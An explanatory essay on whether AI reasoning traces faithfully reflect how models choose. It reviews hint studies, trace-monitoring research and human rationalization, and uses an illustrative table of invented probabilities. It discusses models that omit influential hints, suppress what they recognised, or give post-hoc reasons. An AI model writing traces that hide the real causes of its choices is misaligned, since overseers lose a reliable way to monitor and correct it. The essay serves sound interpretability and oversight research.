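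Even so, hints often changed answers without being acknowledged in the trace. The option of tonight may therefore have influenced the choice even if the trace never mentions it. That influence wouldn't show that the model weighed the option, since a model can respond to a hint just by copying it.

The final answer is even less reliable evidence. In a rougher keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS 120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they recognised, but the prompt only asked them to choose an option, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning even when nothing is being suppressed.

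*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, partly a reply to Barez and colleagues, argues that many omissions make a trace incomplete without making it misleading. Its researchers generated many traces for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of them would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and a hint attributed to a professor, the chance was close to 0.9 with 16 traces. However, a low rate of mentions is enough to produce this. If each trace mentions the hint with probability p, then:

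P(at least one mention in 16 traces) = 1 − (1 − p)^16

With p = 0.13, the result is 0.89. Gemma could evidently mention the professor, but most of its traces may have left him out. For the other two small models, the chance stayed below 0.5, and extra traces hardly helped when the hint was in metadata or marked by black squares. The model that checked for mentions was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found 31% of the real ones.

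### When a mention is only a mention

A trace may mention an option without using it. In Young's table, the two methods differ most on the expert's opinion. The second method counted almost every trace as acknowledging the expert, largely because it accepted any matching phrase. Sonnet classified only about half of the traces as depending on the expert's view, and 24.2% for Qwen3.5-27B. Many traces apparently mentioned the expert but justified the expert's answer on other grounds.

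Some of the gap may come from differences between the judges, since Sonnet found more acknowledgements than the second method when the hint was in metadata. But the same problem arises with alternatives. If a model writes "We could also migrate tonight" and then discusses only Saturday, the trace meets only the first of our conditions for consideration, which is that the option is present in the text.

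### Text that matters but isn't fair

Now suppose the passage about tonight assesses the option, and removing it changes the recommendation. The assessment may still be unfair to tonight.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* found that traces written under the influence of the professor's hint changed answers even when they didn't mention the hint. They made the hinted option more likely and the other options less likely. These changes are largely the same effect, because probability that one option gains usually comes from the others. Still, the result shows that a trace can weaken an alternative because of something it never mentions.

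For example, the engineer's message might say that the manager would prefer Saturday. The model could list five drawbacks of tonight and none of Saturday, without mentioning the manager. Every statement could be true, and the list could strongly affect the recommendation. This would resemble the "nudged reasoning" that Macar and colleagues found, in which a hint influenced which facts the model recalled and questioned. To test for this, an experimenter could change only the manager's preference, from Saturday to tonight. If the model then listed the drawbacks of Saturday, the manager's preference would have shaped an assessment that seemed to be about the facts.

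### Four versions of the migration question

The figures in the next table are invented. They give the probability that the assistant recommends postponing until Saturday. In the original message, the last backup failed. In the changed message, the team has successfully tested a backup, which makes migrating tonight the better option. For the rows without the passage, the experimenter resamples the trace and keeps only continuations that don't discuss tonight.

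| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message, forced answer before any trace | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Original message, full trace | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Original message, without the passage about tonight | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Changed message, forced answer before any trace | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Changed message, fresh full trace | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
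| Changed message, without the passage about tonight | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

In Case 1, removing the passage from the original trace lowers the probability by 0.01, which could easily be chance with a few hundred runs. Changing the message lowers the forced-answer probability from 0.88 to 0.25, so the model's choice responds to the backup before the model writes anything. The passage is post-hoc, but if the model writes in it that the failed backup makes tonight too risky, it gives a reason its choice depends on. An experimenter who ran only the removal test might miss this and dismiss the passage as rationalization.

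These figures are consistent with internal consideration but don't prove it, since a learned rule about backups could also produce them. The passage might also be useful as a check on the model's immediate answer. The experimenter could test this by finding a message for which that answer is wrong and seeing whether writing about tonight corrects it.

Case 2 looks almost identical to Case 1 on the original message. The model is already likely to postpone before it writes, and the passage barely affects the answer. The cases differ on the changed message. The probability of postponing stays at 0.85 in the forced answer, as if waiting were the model's default, but a fresh trace lowers it to 0.20. Removing the passage about tonight raises it back to 0.80. The written assessment therefore produces most of the change, and the trace could overturn the early choice.

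This is good evidence of written consideration, although the runs in which the model never discusses tonight may be unusual in other ways. It does not show how the network produced the assessment.

In Case 3, none of the experimenter's changes makes a difference. If the assistant says it would have recommended tonight had there been a good backup, these figures contradict it. It may still have considered tonight, because other reasons for waiting might be decisive, so the experimenter should also change several merits at once. If the assistant still recommends Saturday in 90% of runs, its claim to have considered tonight seems unfounded. The traces may show whether it recognised the new reasons but failed to act on them.

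In Case 4, the passage raises the probability from 0.60 to 0.90 whether the backup failed or not. The text clearly influences the choice, but the model doesn't seem to be responding to the backup, even if the passage discusses it at length. It might write "the backup failed" when it did and "even tested backups can fail" when it didn't, and argue against tonight both times. The experimenter still needs to change other merits, since the passage might depend on one of them. An outside influence such as the manager's preference could also produce this pattern.

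If we call reasoning genuine when the written text can change the choice, Cases 2 and 4 qualify. If we require the choice to respond to the backup, Cases 1 and 2 qualify. Someone who knows only that the choice was readable early, or only that the passage had an effect, can't tell which case applies.

### How much to trust a trace

Barez and colleagues are the most sceptical researchers discussed here. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using reasoning traces treated them as a way to interpret the model, and they argue that doing so is unsafe without further checks. For them, a trace is faithful only if its reasoning is correct, the answer depends on that reasoning, and the trace includes all the relevant causes. This standard is demanding, but it doesn't require the text to match the internal computation step for step. The post-hoc passage in Case 1 fails the second requirement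 even if its reasoning is correct, because the answer doesn't depend on it.

Deleting a step and changing its content test for different kinds of dependence, though. Barez and colleagues say that a statement is irrelevant if we can replace it with its opposite and still get the same answer. But in one of their examples, someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12" and the model still answers that the square root of 144 is 12. They conclude that the model wasn't relying on that step, but deletion shows only that the model can do without it. Like the driver's glance in the mirror, the step might have changed the outcome if its content had been different.

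Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, are more optimistic, but they ask a different question, namely whether reading traces can help people catch dangerous behaviour. They accept that traces are incomplete. They distinguish tasks for which a model needs to write out its reasoning from tasks for which it merely tends to. In the first case, the trace should contain some of the reasoning the model used. In the second, the trace can still reveal a problem, but a harmless-looking trace is not strong evidence that the model is safe.

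The assistant probably doesn't need a trace to compare two dates. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that even on tasks that do require one, some of the relevant reasoning could stay in the activations while the text contains only the harmless part.

They also warn that traces could become less informative, for example if developers train models to write shorter or more acceptable reasoning. Results for one model may therefore not hold for its successor, even one with the same architecture.

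These two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Barez and colleagues discuss the view that written reasoning forms part of the computation on complex tasks, and accept that faithfulness may need to be judged task by task. Korbak and colleagues recommend traces as one safety measure among several. They differ mainly in emphasis. Barez and colleagues worry about a doctor or lawyer who trusts a convincing explanation, while Korbak and colleagues worry about losing a useful warning sign. Barez and colleagues have the stronger case when the question is whether a model weighed a particular alternative, because a trace can provide a useful warning without accurately describing how the model chose.

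Boppana and colleagues attribute much of the mismatch to how models are trained. They draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers say things that are relevant, well supported, clear and no longer than necessary. Training that rewards correct answers tends to favor relevant and well-supported reasoning, because such reasoning helps a model reach them. But it gives the model little reason to be brief or to reveal that it is already confident, which would account for long traces on easy questions. Boppana and colleagues admit that their explanation works less well for cases where models give reasons that weren't the real ones.

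In a summary of their work, Boppana and colleagues say that by "performative" they mean only that the text doesn't match the model's apparent internal state, not that it is deceptive. To show deception, an experimenter would need further evidence, for example that the model wrote differently when it expected someone to read the trace. They also note that continuing to reason when already confident can make sense if accuracy is all that matters.

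### Rationalization in people

People also give sincere but mistaken explanations of their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

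The experiment resembles the hint studies and has the same limit. The shoppers didn't mention something that had influenced them, but they may still have compared the stockings carefully. They can't have preferred one pair for its better quality, because the pairs were the same.

Barez and colleagues describe a similar case, which Lindsey and colleagues studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model used several routes in parallel, including one that estimated the size of the answer. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. It may have produced the usual explanation of how to add, as shoppers may give the usual reasons for choosing stockings.

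Fiery Cushman, also a psychologist, argues in *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020) that inventing reasons after acting can be useful. Habits, instincts and social norms often contain good information that a person has never put into words. When people work out which beliefs and desires would have made their action sensible, they can use those beliefs and desires in later decisions. Something similar could happen in a conversation with a model. Suppose the assistant chooses Saturday and then writes that a failed backup makes migration unsafe. If the engineer next asks about a second database, the model can attend to that sentence, and a reason that had no effect on the first choice may affect the second. Unlike a person's new belief, this reason normally lasts only as long as the text remains available to the model.

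### What an experimenter can report

A careful report should describe the intervention and its result before using words like "genuine" or "rationalized". For Case 2, it could say that the assistant postponed in 85% of forced answers with either message. With a tested backup and a full trace, it postponed in 20% of runs, compared with 80% when the trace didn't discuss tonight. The experimenter could then conclude that discussing tonight in the trace made the recommendation responsive to the backup, for this model and these messages. The report should also give the number of runs and explain how the experimenter identified passages about tonight, since Young's results show how much such judgements can vary.

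In Case 1, the experimenter would conclude that the model's choice already depended on the backup before the trace began, and that the passage about tonight had no measurable effect on the choice. They could add that the passage named a reason that affected the choice. To claim that the network had compared tonight with Saturday, they would need evidence from the activations.
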